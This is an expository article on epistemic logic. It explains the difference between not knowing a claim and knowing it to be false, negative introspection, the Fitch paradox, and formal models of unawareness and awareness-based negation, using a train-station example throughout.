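# Not Known or Known to Be False: Negation in Logics of Knowledge and Belief

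## What is the difference between not knowing something and knowing it is false?

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, adds to ordinary logic a symbol for "the agent knows that", where the agent may be a person, a computer process or a player in a game. Putting "not" before this symbol means that the agent does not know a statement to be true, while putting it after the symbol means that the agent knows the statement is false. People who work on mathematical proof, databases and rule-based programs handle the same distinction with other tools, such as a second kind of negation, a third truth value, or rules for drawing conclusions from missing information.

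Suppose that Mira and Tom both want the 9.15 train. Mira has just walked into the station and doesn't know whether it is running. Tom has read the departure board, which lists it as cancelled. Neither knows that the train is running, but Tom knows that it isn't, so he can look for a bus, while Mira should check the board first. Write p for "the 9.15 is running today", K for "the agent knows that", and ¬ for "not". Then ¬Kp (not known) is true of both travellers, but K¬p (known to be false) is true only of Tom.

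### Worlds the agent cannot rule out

The usual way to give these symbols a meaning comes from the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of the subject in 1951, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Hintikka's book has been its foundational text since it appeared. A possible world is a complete way things could be. An agent's information rules out some worlds, and the agent knows exactly what is true in all the worlds that remain. Hintikka still held this view in 2007, when he described knowledge as "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" and added that most of epistemic logic needs nothing more (quoted in Rendsvig and Symons, *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, 2019).

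Hintikka himself worked with partial descriptions of worlds. The version now in use is the Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. It has three parts: a set of worlds, a relation for each agent that links a world to the worlds the agent cannot rule out when in it, and a valuation, which fixes the basic claims that hold at each world. Two clauses do the work here:

- ¬A is true at a world exactly when A is not true there.
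- KA is true at a world exactly when A is true at every world the agent cannot rule out from there.

The station example needs three worlds. The train runs on time in w1, runs late in w2, and does not run in w3, so p is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3. The board shows only "running" or "cancelled", so Tom, who has read it, can tell w3 from the other two worlds but cannot tell w1 from w2. Mira cannot tell any of them apart.

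| Traveller and actual world | Worlds left in | Kp | K¬p | ¬Kp | ¬K¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, at w1 or w2 | w1, w2 | true | false | false | true |
| Tom, at w3 | w3 | false | true | true | false |
| Mira, at any of the three | w1, w2, w3 | false | false | true | true |

At w3 the train is not running, so p is false there. Mira has not ruled out w3, so Kp is false. K¬p is also false, because it requires p to be false in every world she has not ruled out, and p is true in two of them. So ¬Kp requires p to be false in at least one remaining world, while K¬p requires it to be false in all of them. The last column of the table, ¬K¬p, requires p to be true in at least one remaining world. Hintikka had a separate symbol for ¬K¬p, which *Some Reflections on Quantified Epistemic Logic* (1972) glosses as "it is possible, for all that a knows, that".

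The encyclopedia entry gives an example in which a lack of information is easy to mistake for information. Zoe can hear her yard but cannot see it. Her hen always clucks and her dog never barks, and today the hen is in the yard and the dog is not. Zoe knows that the hen is there. She does not know that the dog is there, but she also does not know that it is absent, because she would hear no barking either way.

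### Three positions on a claim

An agent can know that a claim p is true (Kp), know that it is false (K¬p), or know neither (¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p, where ∧ means "and"). Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023), in *An elementary belief function logic*, describe these cases using sets. The agent's epistemic state is the set of worlds the agent has not ruled out, and it must contain at least one world. The claim p holds in all of these worlds, in none of them, or in only some. On their view, "unknown" describes the third kind of state and is not a truth value, since the train is either running or not, whatever Mira has heard.

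They also note that an agent who is asked about p can always give one of the three answers, but someone else may not be able to tell which answer it will be. For example, if Mira has watched Tom read the board, she knows that he knows whether the train is running, since either Kp or K¬p is true of him at each of w1, w2 and w3. She does not know which. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example about a job interview, where Bob knows that Alice knows whether she will be on time but does not know this himself.

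Negated English sentences about belief and knowledge often suggest more than their literal meaning. "Mira doesn't believe the train is running" usually comes across as "Mira believes it isn't", an effect linguists call neg-raising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) explains that the hearer assumes Mira has made up her mind, so if she doesn't believe p, she must believe ¬p. The same entry traces the observation to Anselm's remarks on Latin in the twelfth century and finds the effect in many languages, although the philosopher W. V. Quine attributed it to a quirk of English. With "know", the suggestion is different: "Mira doesn't know that the train is cancelled" strongly suggests that it *is* cancelled. The formula ¬Kp doesn't suggest that p is true or that Mira believes ¬p.

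In traditional logical terms, ¬Kp is the *contradictory* of Kp, so exactly one of them is true. K¬p is a *contrary* of Kp, so the two cannot both be true but can both be false, as they are for Mira. A contrary always entails the contradictory, but not vice versa.

Three more formulas name situations that "doesn't know" tends to blur together. B is the operator for "the agent believes that".

- Not knowing whether p: ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.
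- Unknown truth: p ∧ ¬Kp.
- False belief: Bp ∧ ¬p.

Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri (2023), in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*, find the first formula in Hintikka's book and credit the second to Frederic Fitch's 1963 work. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, illustrate the third with a woman who believes that her brother is in Rome when he is not. All three formulas are stronger than ¬Kp.

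Some epistemologists hold that ignorance is just the absence of knowledge, which would make ¬Kp the formula for it. Kubyshkina and Petrolo object with the example of a person who does not know that 1+1=3 because she knows it is false. Many philosophers refuse to call her ignorant. *Knowledge and ignorance in Belnap–Dunn logic* (2023) raises a similar worry. Nobody with consistent beliefs knows a contradiction, so the simple definition makes everyone with consistent beliefs ignorant of every contradiction. The objection is fair, but it concerns the word "ignorance". The formula ¬Kp is still clear, and it is true both of people with no information about p and of people with decisive information against it.

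### What separates knowledge from belief

Four axioms come up throughout the literature. Each corresponds to a condition on which worlds the agent leaves in. (Axiom K and the operator K share a letter and nothing else.)

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | Whoever knows that p implies q, and knows p, knows q | None; it holds in every model |
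| T | Kp → p | Whatever the agent knows is true | The actual world is always among those left in |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | Whoever believes p does not also believe ¬p | At least one world is left in |
| 4 | Kp → KKp | Whoever knows p knows that they know it | Any world the agent can reach in two steps, they can reach in one |

Knowledge obeys axiom T and belief does not, which Hintikka took to be the defining difference between them. Belief obeys the weaker axiom D. T implies D, because if the actual world is among the worlds an agent considers possible, then the agent considers at least one world possible. Aldini and colleagues accordingly give knowledge the axioms K, T and 4, give belief K and D, and link the two with Kp → Bp, meaning that whatever one knows, one also believes.

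Suppose Mira has not read the board but takes it for granted that trains run. The worlds that fit her beliefs are then w1 and w2, although her knowledge rules out none of the three. If the actual world is w3, Bp is true and p is false, so T fails for belief. D still holds, because her beliefs are consistent with w1 and w2.

Axiom 4, which says that whoever knows p knows that they know it, is more disputed. Hintikka defended it by arguing that a person who claims to know p undertakes to stand by p whatever they learn later. Timothy Williamson has argued against it because much of our knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Hintikka rejected the companion principle of negative introspection, which says that whoever does not know p knows that they do not.

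Axiom K is a large idealisation. Together with the standard rule that the agent knows every logical truth, it implies that the agent knows every consequence of what they know. Hintikka said early in his book that no actual person can be credited with that. The next two proofs use only T, or D in the case of belief, so they also hold for much weaker reasoners.

### Why the two cannot merge

Knowing that p is false implies not knowing p. Suppose K¬p. By T, p is false. If Kp held as well, T would make p true. So Kp does not hold, which gives

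K¬p → ¬Kp.

Axiom T does not hold for belief, but axiom D is enough to show that an agent with consistent beliefs who believes p is false does not also believe p. D is the principle Bp → ¬B¬p, and its contrapositive is B¬p → ¬Bp.

If p is an unknown truth for an agent, then the agent does not know whether p. They do not know p by assumption, and by T they do not know ¬p, because p is true. Conversely, as Fan (2026) shows in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, if someone does not know whether p, then whichever of p and ¬p is true is an unknown truth. False belief also implies not knowing whether. Mira at w3 falsely believes p, so she does not know p, and if she knew ¬p she would believe it too and her beliefs would be inconsistent. Aldini and colleagues prove that whoever does not know whether p has a false belief on the matter, a true belief that falls short of knowledge, or no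 belief either way. *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (2024) has a single operator for being wrong about p in either direction, and several logicians take operators of this sort as basic instead of defining them from K.

Treating "not known" and "known to be false" as the same thing would require adding the converse, ¬Kp → K¬p, as a law for every claim p.

1. ¬Kp → K¬p (the new law)
2. K¬p → ¬p (axiom T, applied to ¬p)
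3. ¬Kp → ¬p (from 1 and 2)
4. p → Kp (from 3, turned round)
5. Kp ↔ p (from 4, and axiom T applied to p)

If not knowing a claim implied knowing that it is false (¬Kp → K¬p), then by T the agent would know every truth, and Kp would be equivalent to p. An unknown truth, p ∧ ¬Kp, would become the contradiction p ∧ ¬p, and not knowing whether p would also become a contradiction. The law also limits which worlds the agent can consider possible. If the agent considers two different worlds possible, take a claim that is true at one and false at the other. The agent knows neither the claim nor its negation, so the law fails. The law therefore allows at most one world, which by T must be the actual one. This rules out Mira's case, since she considers three worlds possible.

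The law ¬Kp → K¬p is harmless when applied to a single question. It is equivalent to "Kp or K¬p", which means that the agent knows whether p, and Tom does know whether the train is running. Had the board said "running", he would still not have known whether the train was on time. Extending the law from one question that the agent has settled to all questions ruins the logic. A hearer who takes "doesn't believe" to mean "believes not" similarly assumes that the person has an opinion, but only on the question at hand.

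The corresponding law for belief, ¬Bp → B¬p, has weaker consequences. Together with D, it means that the agent considers exactly one world possible, which need not be the actual one. The agent then has an opinion on everything, so the logic rules out agnosticism but still allows false beliefs.

### Excluded middle and explosion

All of this has relied on *classical negation*, for which ¬p is true exactly when p is not true. Two laws come with it.

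The first is *excluded middle*, p ∨ ¬p ("p or not p"), which holds for every claim at every world. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare it with several similar formulas that contain K. Kp ∨ ¬Kp, which says that the agent knows p or does not, is valid because it is an instance of the law. K(p ∨ ¬p) is also valid, so Mira knows that the train is either running or not running. Kp ∨ K¬p is not valid, because Mira knows neither that the train is running nor that it is not. The proof above also uses excluded middle. Without it, line 3 yields only p → ¬¬Kp, which says that a true p cannot be *un*known, and the last step to Kp needs Kp ∨ ¬Kp as an assumption.

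The second law is *explosion*, which holds that everything follows from a contradiction. If p is true, then "p or q" is true for any q. If ¬p is also true, then p is ruled out, so q must be true. In terms of worlds, no world makes both p and ¬p true, so no world makes both true and q false.

Explosion hardly matters for knowledge, because T rules out knowing a contradiction. It matters a good deal for belief. Suppose Mira reads "running" on the board, hears over the loudspeaker that the train is cancelled, and believes both. No world fits what she believes, so there is none where a claim could fail, and the clause for B implies that she believes everything, including that the station is under water. Axiom D rules out this state, so a logic that includes it cannot describe her. Describing her requires a negation without explosion, which is called *paraconsistent*. A negation that gives up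 excluded middle is called *paracomplete*.

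## If you do not know something, do you know that you do not?

Mira does not know whether the 9.15 is running, and she knows that she does not. Many epistemic logics include a law that anyone who does not know something knows that they do not know it. This law, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, is called negative introspection or axiom 5, and Hintikka rejected it. It looks similar to ¬Kp → K¬p, which would make everyone know every truth, but it requires far less, because Mira can satisfy it without knowing whether the train is running.

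### Agents who can check everything they know

Axiom 5 holds when the relation between worlds is *Euclidean*, meaning that if the agent at a world x can rule out neither y nor z, then at y she cannot rule out z. Suppose that at x she does not know p, because p is false at some world z that she cannot rule out. To know that she does not know p, she must also fail to know it at every world y that she cannot rule out at x. The Euclidean condition ensures this, because at each such y she still cannot rule out z.

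Adding axiom T makes the condition stricter, because the agent at x then cannot rule out x itself. So if she cannot rule out y at x, she cannot rule out x at y either. Axiom 4 follows too. The worlds then split into groups, and the agent always knows which group she is in but cannot tell apart the worlds inside it. Logicians call this system S5. Both travellers fitted S5, since Tom had the groups {w1, w2} and {w3}, and Mira had one group of three.

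The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens axiom 5 to a closed-world assumption, on which the agent has a complete overview of the possible worlds and of her own information. A timetable database comes close to this. Suppose it holds a finite list of true entries and counts as knowing whatever is on the list. If it is asked about a 9.15 departure that is not listed, it can search the whole list, find nothing, and report that it does not know. Computer scientists and game theorists often want to model agents like this, and many of them use S5.

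The database's success depends on two conditions. First, the search has to cover everything, a condition that a person who has never considered the question does not meet. Second, the entries have to be true. If a clerk has typed "9.15 running" by mistake, a complete search will find the entry, and the database will report knowledge it does not have.

### Taking yourself to know

Hintikka objected to axiom 5 because of the way information grows. Suppose an agent has learned something more in situation s2 than she knew in situation s1. On his account, s2 is an alternative to s1 because in s2 she still knows everything she knew in s1. But s1 is not an alternative to s2, since in s1 she lacks some of that knowledge, so the relation holds in only one direction. Given T and 4, which he accepted, axiom 5 holds if and only if the relation always holds in both directions.

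Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Logic 2* gives a more direct objection, based on the kind of mistake the clerk makes. Suppose Mira has a phone app that shows "running". At w1 and w2 the app is working properly, and she knows from it that the train is running. At w3 the app has failed to update and the train is cancelled. There she believes p and believes that she knows it, but she does not know it, because p is false. If she knew that she did not know it, she would believe that she did not, which would contradict her belief that she does. So at w3 both ¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp are true, and axiom 5 fails.

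| Mira with the app | Worlds left in | Kp | K¬Kp |
|---|---|---|---|
| at w1 or w2 | w1, w2 | true | false |
| at w3 | w1, w2, w3 | false | false |

One could keep axiom 5 by arguing that Mira cannot rule out w3 at w1, because the screen looks the same in all three worlds. But then she never learns anything from an app that could conceivably fail. By the same reasoning, nobody knows that they have hands, because a brain in a vat could have the same experiences. Most epistemologists reject this conclusion. According to San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, they almost unanimously reject negative introspection, and this includes most defenders of axiom 4. S5 remains reasonable for a narrower notion, on which an agent "knows" something only if her information strictly rules out its being false.

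### Four assumptions that make belief infallible

Axiom 5 does more damage once belief joins knowledge in the same logic. Take these four assumptions:

- Kp → Bp: whatever the agent knows, she believes.
- Bp → BKp: whatever she believes, she believes that she knows.
- Bp → ¬B¬p: her beliefs are consistent (axiom D).
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp: axiom 5.

The second fits belief in a strong sense, conviction without any doubt. Now suppose the agent believes p.

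1. Bp (assumption)
2. BKp (from 1, by the second principle)
3. ¬B¬Kp (from 2, by consistency applied to Kp)
4. ¬K¬Kp (from 3: if she knew ¬Kp, she would believe it)
5. Kp (from 4, by axiom 5 turned round)
6. p (from 5, by axiom T)

So Bp → Kp, and no belief is ever false. With the first principle, Bp and Kp become equivalent, so the logic no longer distinguishes belief from knowledge. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this result in 1986. In the case of Mira and her broken app, the error comes at line 5. Lines 1 to 4 describe her correctly at w3, but by axiom 5 her failure to notice her ignorance implies that she knows the train is running.

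Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four assumptions prevents the collapse. Joseph Halpern found in 1996 that weakening the first is enough, but each of these solutions has a drawback.

| Change | What it allows | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Bp → BKp | Mira believes p while knowing that she does not know it | Nobody can wrongly believe that they know something |
| Drop consistency | False beliefs | Anyone with a false belief believes everything |
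| Keep Kp → Bp only for claims without K or B in them | False convictions | Mira can know that she does not know p and still believe that she does |
| Drop axiom 5 | Ignorance that the agent does not notice | Knowledge needs a logic weaker than S5 |

The first change suits mild belief. When Mira merely took it for granted that trains run, she believed p but could have said at once that she didn't know it. Many computer scientists work this way, with S5 for knowledge and a separate logic for belief. But lines 3 to 5 still apply to anyone who believes that she *knows* p, so the model still can't represent the Mira with the broken app. Under the second change, the other three assumptions give Mira contradictory beliefs whenever she is wrong about p. By axiom 5 she knows, and so believes, that she does not know p, but she also believes that she does. Unless negation tolerates contradictions,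 she then believes everything.

That leaves the fourth change, and philosophers have proposed several logics between S4 (axioms K, T and 4) and S5. Franz von Kutschera argued for S4.4, which keeps negative introspection for true claims: if p is true and you do not know it, you know that you do not. This handles false beliefs but not beliefs that are true by luck, the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous. Suppose the app has been frozen on "running" for a week, and today the train happens to run. Mira's belief is true, but she hardly knows it, and since she thinks she knows, she does not know that she doesn't. Wolfgang Lenzen's S4.2 allows cases like hers, as does S4.3, which van der Hoek defended.

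### Belief as the possibility of knowledge

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, arrives at S4.2 from assumptions about belief. He rejects axiom 5 for knowledge, because an agent who wrongly believes that she knows something could know of her ignorance only by having inconsistent beliefs. He keeps a version for belief: ¬Bp → K¬Bp, so an agent who does not believe p knows that she does not. (If she does believe p, she knows that too.) To these he adds S4 for knowledge and the first three principles from the list above. The system has a surprising theorem:

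Bp ↔ ¬K¬Kp.

Lines 1 to 4 of the earlier derivation prove one half. For the other half, suppose that the agent does not believe p. Then she knows that she does not believe it. She also knows that she believes whatever she knows, so she knows that she does not know p (K¬Kp). By contraposition, if she does not know that she does not know p, she believes p.

You believe p when, for all you know, you know p. At w3 Mira cannot rule out that she is at w1, where the app is right and she knows that the train is running, so at w3 she believes it. Before she looked at the app, she knew that she did not know it, so she did not believe it. Negative introspection fails for p exactly when ¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp are both true, which in this system means that you believe p without knowing it. So someone who does not believe p always knows that they do not know p.

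With belief defined this way, the consistency axiom becomes a principle about knowledge alone, ¬K¬Kp → K¬K¬p. If you believe p, you know that you do not know p to be false. S4.2 adds this axiom to S4. The axiom holds when, for any two worlds the agent cannot rule out, there is a world she could not rule out from either. In *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*, Gamboa Guzman and Rozier (2024) used a proof assistant to check that the theorems of S4.2 are exactly the formulas true in all models that meet this condition and those for T and 4.

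Stalnaker uses "belief" to mean subjective certainty, and much of what people call belief ("I believe it's platform 4") falls short of that. The definition also depends on axiom 4. Klein, Roy and Gratzl, in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* (2018), remove axiom 4 and find that Stalnaker's other axioms still give the same logic of belief. But if we start from the definition instead, together with T and the extra axiom of S4.2, an agent can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q". Anyone who rejects axiom 4, as Williamson does, therefore has to choose between Stalnaker's other axioms and the definition.

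In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017), Bjorndahl and Özgün go further and argue that the axioms look plausible only because "knows" changes meaning between them. Sometimes it refers to what an agent knows from the evidence she has, and sometimes to what she could come to know from evidence she could gather. They give these two notions separate operators and define belief from both. If they are right, "for all you know, you know p" mixes what Mira knows now with what she could find out.

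### Truths that nobody can know

No agent, however good her introspection, can know both that something is true and that she does not know it. Suppose the train is running and Mira does not know it. Then p ∧ ¬Kp is true, but Mira cannot know this conjunction.

1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp) (assumption)
2. Kp ∧ K¬Kp (from 1: whoever knows a conjunction knows both parts)
3. Kp ∧ ¬Kp (from 2, by T)

Mira cannot know both that p is true and that she does not know p. This is related to G. E. Moore's puzzle about asserting "p, but I don't believe it". She may know that she does not know p, and Tom may know both that p is true and that she does not know it. If Tom tells her, "The train is running and you don't know it", he says something true that becomes false as soon as she learns from him that the train is running.

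Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that uses this fact against a claim some philosophers have held, that every truth is knowable, at least in principle. In symbols, the claim is p → ◇Kp, where ◇ means "it is possible that" and K now means "somebody knows that".

1. Suppose that some truth p is unknown: p ∧ ¬Kp.
2. This is itself a truth, so it must be knowable: ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
3. But K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is a contradiction, so it is not possible.
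4. Hence there are no unknown truths: ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp), for every p.
5. Hence p → Kp: every truth is known.

San credits Fitch's proof to Alonzo Church, who gave it in an anonymous referee report. Hardly anyone accepts line 5, so defenders of knowability have to amend their principle, reinterpret "knowable", or, like the intuitionists, reject the step from line 4 to line 5. The first option has some merit, because nothing in the argument suggests that p itself is unknowable. Mira can find out about the train by reading the board. The trouble comes from applying the principle to a claim about what nobody knows, and restricting it to claims about trains and the like would avoid this. But defenders then need a reason for the restriction other than the wish to avoid line 5.

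*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) classifies the sentences that are unknowable in this way for four logics. Yamada calls a claim unbelievable if no agent in any model believes it, and unknowable if no agent in any model believes it while it is true. True belief is weaker than knowledge, so any claim that is unknowable in this sense is also unknowable in the ordinary sense.

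| Logic | Unbelievable claims | Is "p, and I don't believe p" believable? |
|---|---|---|
| K (no conditions) | None | Yes |
| KD (consistent beliefs) | Contradictions only | Yes |
| KD45 (consistent beliefs, both introspection axioms) | Exactly the unknowable ones | No |
| S5 | Exactly the unknowable ones | No |

In all four logics, a claim A is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to "A, and the agent does not believe A". This nearly restates the definition. A more useful result is a test for KD45 and S5, where any claim can be rewritten as a list of alternatives, each made up of plain facts, things the agent believes and things she considers possible. The claim is unknowable if, whichever alternatives she accepts, the facts and beliefs contradict each other or something she considers possible. For example, "The train is running and I don't know it" is unknowable because believing that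 the train is running contradicts considering it possible that it is not. In S5, the unknowable claims are also those that always become false if someone truthfully announces them often enough.

A small change can make such a claim knowable. If Mira knows that the train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, but not which, she can know that either it leaves from platform 1 and she doesn't know that, or it leaves from platform 2 and she doesn't know that. So she can know that there is a truth she doesn't know, as long as she doesn't know which one. With several agents, one may be able to know a claim that another cannot. For example, Tom can know the claim "Tom knows the train is running, but for all Mira knows, he doesn't", but Mira cannot.

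### Could you at least find out?

Someone who gives up axiom 5 may want to keep a fallback: whoever does not know p *could* know that they do not. The usual obstacles are things like poor eyesight or misleading evidence, and these could have been absent. Call this principle weak 5 and its positive counterpart weak 4:

- Weak 5: ¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp.
- Weak 4: Kp → ◇KKp.

San proves that the two together imply the full axioms 4 and 5, using only T and the standard idealisation that agents know the consequences of what they know. Here Mp abbreviates ¬K¬p ("for all she knows, p"), and q is the claim p ∧ ¬KKMp.

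1. q (assumption)
2. Mq (from 1, by T)
3. ◇KMq (from 2, by weak 5, since Mq is the same as ¬K¬q)
4. ◇◇◇KKKMq (from 3, by weak 4 twice)
5. ◇◇◇(KKKMp ∧ KKKM¬KKMp) (from 4, splitting q into its parts)
6. ◇◇◇(KKKMp ∧ ¬KKKMp) (from 5, because M¬KKMp is the same as ¬KKKMp, and by T)

Line 6 is impossible, so q is never true, and p → KKMp holds for every p. By T, this gives p → KMp. Replacing p with ¬p and taking the contrapositive gives MKp → p. Replacing p with Kp in p → KKMp gives Kp → KKMKp. Since MKp implies p, it follows that Kp → KKp, which is axiom 4. Axiom 5 then follows from axiom 4 and p → KMp by a standard proof.

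The structure is like Fitch's, and San points out that both weak principles are special cases of the claim that every truth is knowable. Neither weak principle alone implies its full version, as San shows with models in which the weak one holds and the full one fails. But anyone who accepts axiom 4 and rejects axiom 5, as Hintikka and Stalnaker do, must also reject weak 5 and so accept that some ignorance is impossible to notice.

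In Stalnaker's system, you can fail to know something without knowing that you do not know it. Let r be the claim "if I believe the train is running, it is running". At w3, Mira believes the train is running but it is not, so r is false and she does not know it. In this logic everyone always believes that their own beliefs are true, so Mira believes r in every situation. Stalnaker defines believing something as not knowing that you do not know it, so she can never know that she does not know r.

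Those who reject axiom 4 have more freedom, since they can keep one weak principle or neither. San does not think the sceptical cases settle whether they should accept weak 5. The brain-in-a-vat argument would have to show that such a brain could not possibly know its situation, but the brain might learn the truth by other means, such as divine revelation.

The proof also limits what any procedure for checking one's own knowledge can do. An ideal scan would take a claim, search everything the agent knows, and always correctly answer "known" or "not known". If the agent could always come to know the scan's answer, both weak principles would be true, and so would axioms 4 and 5. The timetable database can have such a scan, because all its entries are true. For an agent who can mistake a false belief for knowledge, any scan must sometimes give a wrong answer, no answer, or an answer she cannot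 come to know.

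## What if the agent has never considered the question?

You can't check whether you know a claim that you have never thought of, and people have never thought of much of what they don't know. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) describe a man who signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one. (The example comes from Hart's experience with his own house.) Let p be the claim that the regulations forbid the driveway. The man doesn't know p, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know it. Suppose that his neighbour is also planning a driveway, has heard that there are rules, and is waiting for the city to reply. Neither of them knows whether p is true (¬Kp and ¬K¬p), but only the neighbour has a reason to put off signing.

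The neighbour has suspended judgement. In *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, Elliott (2018) says a person suspends judgement after entertaining a claim and finding too little reason to believe or disbelieve it. His example of someone who hasn't done so is Iggy, who lives in an isolated tribe and has no concept of a kangaroo. Iggy doesn't believe that the eastern grey kangaroo lives as far north as the Cape York Peninsula, but he isn't agnostic about it either, because he can't have the thought. Elliott uses "unaware" for cases like Iggy's. Other authors also use it for claims that a person isn't attending to, hasn't taken into account, or couldn't derive in the time available. The man with the driveway has all the concepts he needs, so he is aware of p in Elliott's sense, but he never took it into account.

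### Why possible worlds leave no room for unawareness

In 1994, Modica and Rustichini proposed a definition of unawareness that uses only K, under which an agent is unaware of p when she doesn't know p and doesn't know that she doesn't. This definition counts some confident mistakes as unawareness. Mira with the broken phone app meets it at w3, even though she is looking at the word "running" and believes it.

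Dekel and colleagues leave unawareness undefined. They write U for "the agent is unaware of" and ask only that it obey three principles:

- *Plausibility*, Up → ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp: whoever is unaware of p doesn't know p, and doesn't know that she doesn't.
- *KU introspection*, ¬KUp: nobody knows, of a particular claim, that she is unaware of it. (She may well know that there is something she is unaware of.)
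- *AU introspection*, Up → UUp: whoever is unaware of p is also unaware of being unaware of p.

They then add *necessitation*, the standard rule that the agent knows whatever is true at every world.

1. Up (assumption)
2. UUp (from 1, by AU introspection)
3. ¬K¬KUp (from 2, by plausibility applied to Up)
4. ¬KUp is true at every world (KU introspection)
5. K¬KUp (from 4, by necessitation)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. Replacing necessitation with *monotonicity*, the rule that whoever knows a claim knows what it implies, gives a result that is nearly as bad. By lines 3 and 4, the agent fails to know something that is true at every world. Every claim implies it, so if she knew anything, she would know it too. Overlooking one driveway rule would therefore leave the man knowing nothing. Both rules hold for K in possible-worlds models, so giving up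 one of them doesn't help.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with their own Sherlock Holmes story. If a man had broken in, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had broken in, the cat would have howled. Holmes hears neither and concludes that nobody came. Watson also hears neither but concludes nothing, so in the quiet world he still thinks that a man, a dog or nobody could have broken in. There he doesn't know that a man broke in, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on at every level, which looks like unawareness. But if we define unawareness as this lack of knowledge at every level, "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is true only in the quiet world. Watson always knows that he doesn't know he is in the quiet world, so by this definition he is not unaware of his own unawareness, and AU introspection fails. Plausibility and KU introspection both hold in this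 model, and Dekel and colleagues conclude that the main conflict is between AU introspection and possible worlds.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, blames necessitation instead. He argues that an agent who is unaware of something already violates necessitation, so the violation can't count against the model, and he replaces necessitation with a revised rule. Dropping it without a replacement isn't enough, however. Surely someone who is aware of p knows that p implies p. Dekel and colleagues prove that if we add this modest requirement to the three principles, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

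That second proof assumes that two claims true at exactly the same worlds are interchangeable for the agent, and that every claim is either true or false at every world. Dekel and colleagues would rather give up the second assumption. They think an unaware agent's worlds should leave p out, so that it is neither true nor false there. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a generalised model in which several agents can be unaware of different things. The first assumption is also open to doubt, and logicians working on belief had given it up a decade before the impossibility proof.

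### Implicit and explicit belief

These logicians wanted to avoid *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that an agent believes every consequence of her beliefs. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, split belief in two. *Explicit* beliefs are those the agent actually holds, and *implicit* beliefs are whatever would be true if the world were as she takes it to be. Below, B stands for implicit belief, since it obeys the clause that B has had so far, E for explicit belief, and A for "the agent is aware of". (The original papers use other letters, and their B is explicit belief.)

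Levesque evaluates explicit belief at *situations*, which may support the truth of a claim, its falsity, both or neither. The agent explicitly believes p if every situation she hasn't ruled out supports the truth of p. Suppose Mira believes both the board that says "running" and the loudspeaker that says "cancelled". A situation can support both claims without supporting "the station is under water", so she need not believe that. She also need not believe every logical truth, since a situation that supports neither the truth nor the falsity of p doesn't support "p or not p".

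In *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, Reichgelt (1989) objects that a situation is meant to be a part of a possible world, and no part of a possible world makes a claim both true and false. He also reports a limitation that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern found. An agent counts as aware of p if she explicitly believes "p or not p". In Levesque's logic, anyone aware of all the basic claims in a logical truth explicitly believes it, however long it would take to check.

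Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, which became a journal article in 1988, went back to ordinary worlds and gave the agent an *awareness set* at each one. This is a list of sentences, and it may be any list at all. The agent explicitly believes p if p is true in every world she leaves in and is also on her list:

Ep ↔ Bp ∧ Ap.

Defining explicit knowledge from K in the same way avoids the impossibility proof. Suppose a sentence is on the list exactly when all the basic claims in it are. Any sentence about being unaware of p contains p, so an agent who is unaware of p is also unaware of being unaware of it, as AU introspection requires. She would have to be aware of p to know explicitly that she is unaware of it, so KU introspection holds, and plausibility holds for a similar reason. Necessitation fails, since the man who never thought about driveway rules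 doesn't explicitly know that they either forbid his driveway or don't. He may still explicitly know that the train is running or it isn't, though that sentence is true at the same worlds.

If an agent explicitly believes p and "p implies q", she implicitly believes q, so she can fail to believe q explicitly only if q is not in her awareness set. She must then be aware of "p implies q" without being aware of q, which Reichgelt finds counterintuitive.

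### A negation that requires awareness

In *Awareness, Negation and Logical Omniscience*, Huang and Kwast (1990) attribute part of the trouble to negation. They call the usual clause for ¬ "somewhat against our intuitions". They argue that when we can't conclude p, we don't necessarily conclude ¬p, because we may have run out of time or never thought of p.

The observation is right, but it doesn't count against the clause, which concerns what is true at a world and not what an agent can conclude. The step they reject goes from ¬Kp to K¬p, and no standard logic of knowledge allows it. In fact they keep the usual clause, under the name *general negation* (¬), and add a second connective beside it. Their *awareness-based strong negation*, written ~ₐ here, says that a claim is false and the agent is aware of it:

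~ₐp ↔ ¬p ∧ Ap.

It shares only a name with the strong negation of other logics, which means direct refutation.

The awareness sets here aren't arbitrary. Huang and Kwast impose four conditions on them:

1. The agent is aware of p exactly when she is aware of ¬p.
2. She is aware of "p and q" exactly when she is aware of both.
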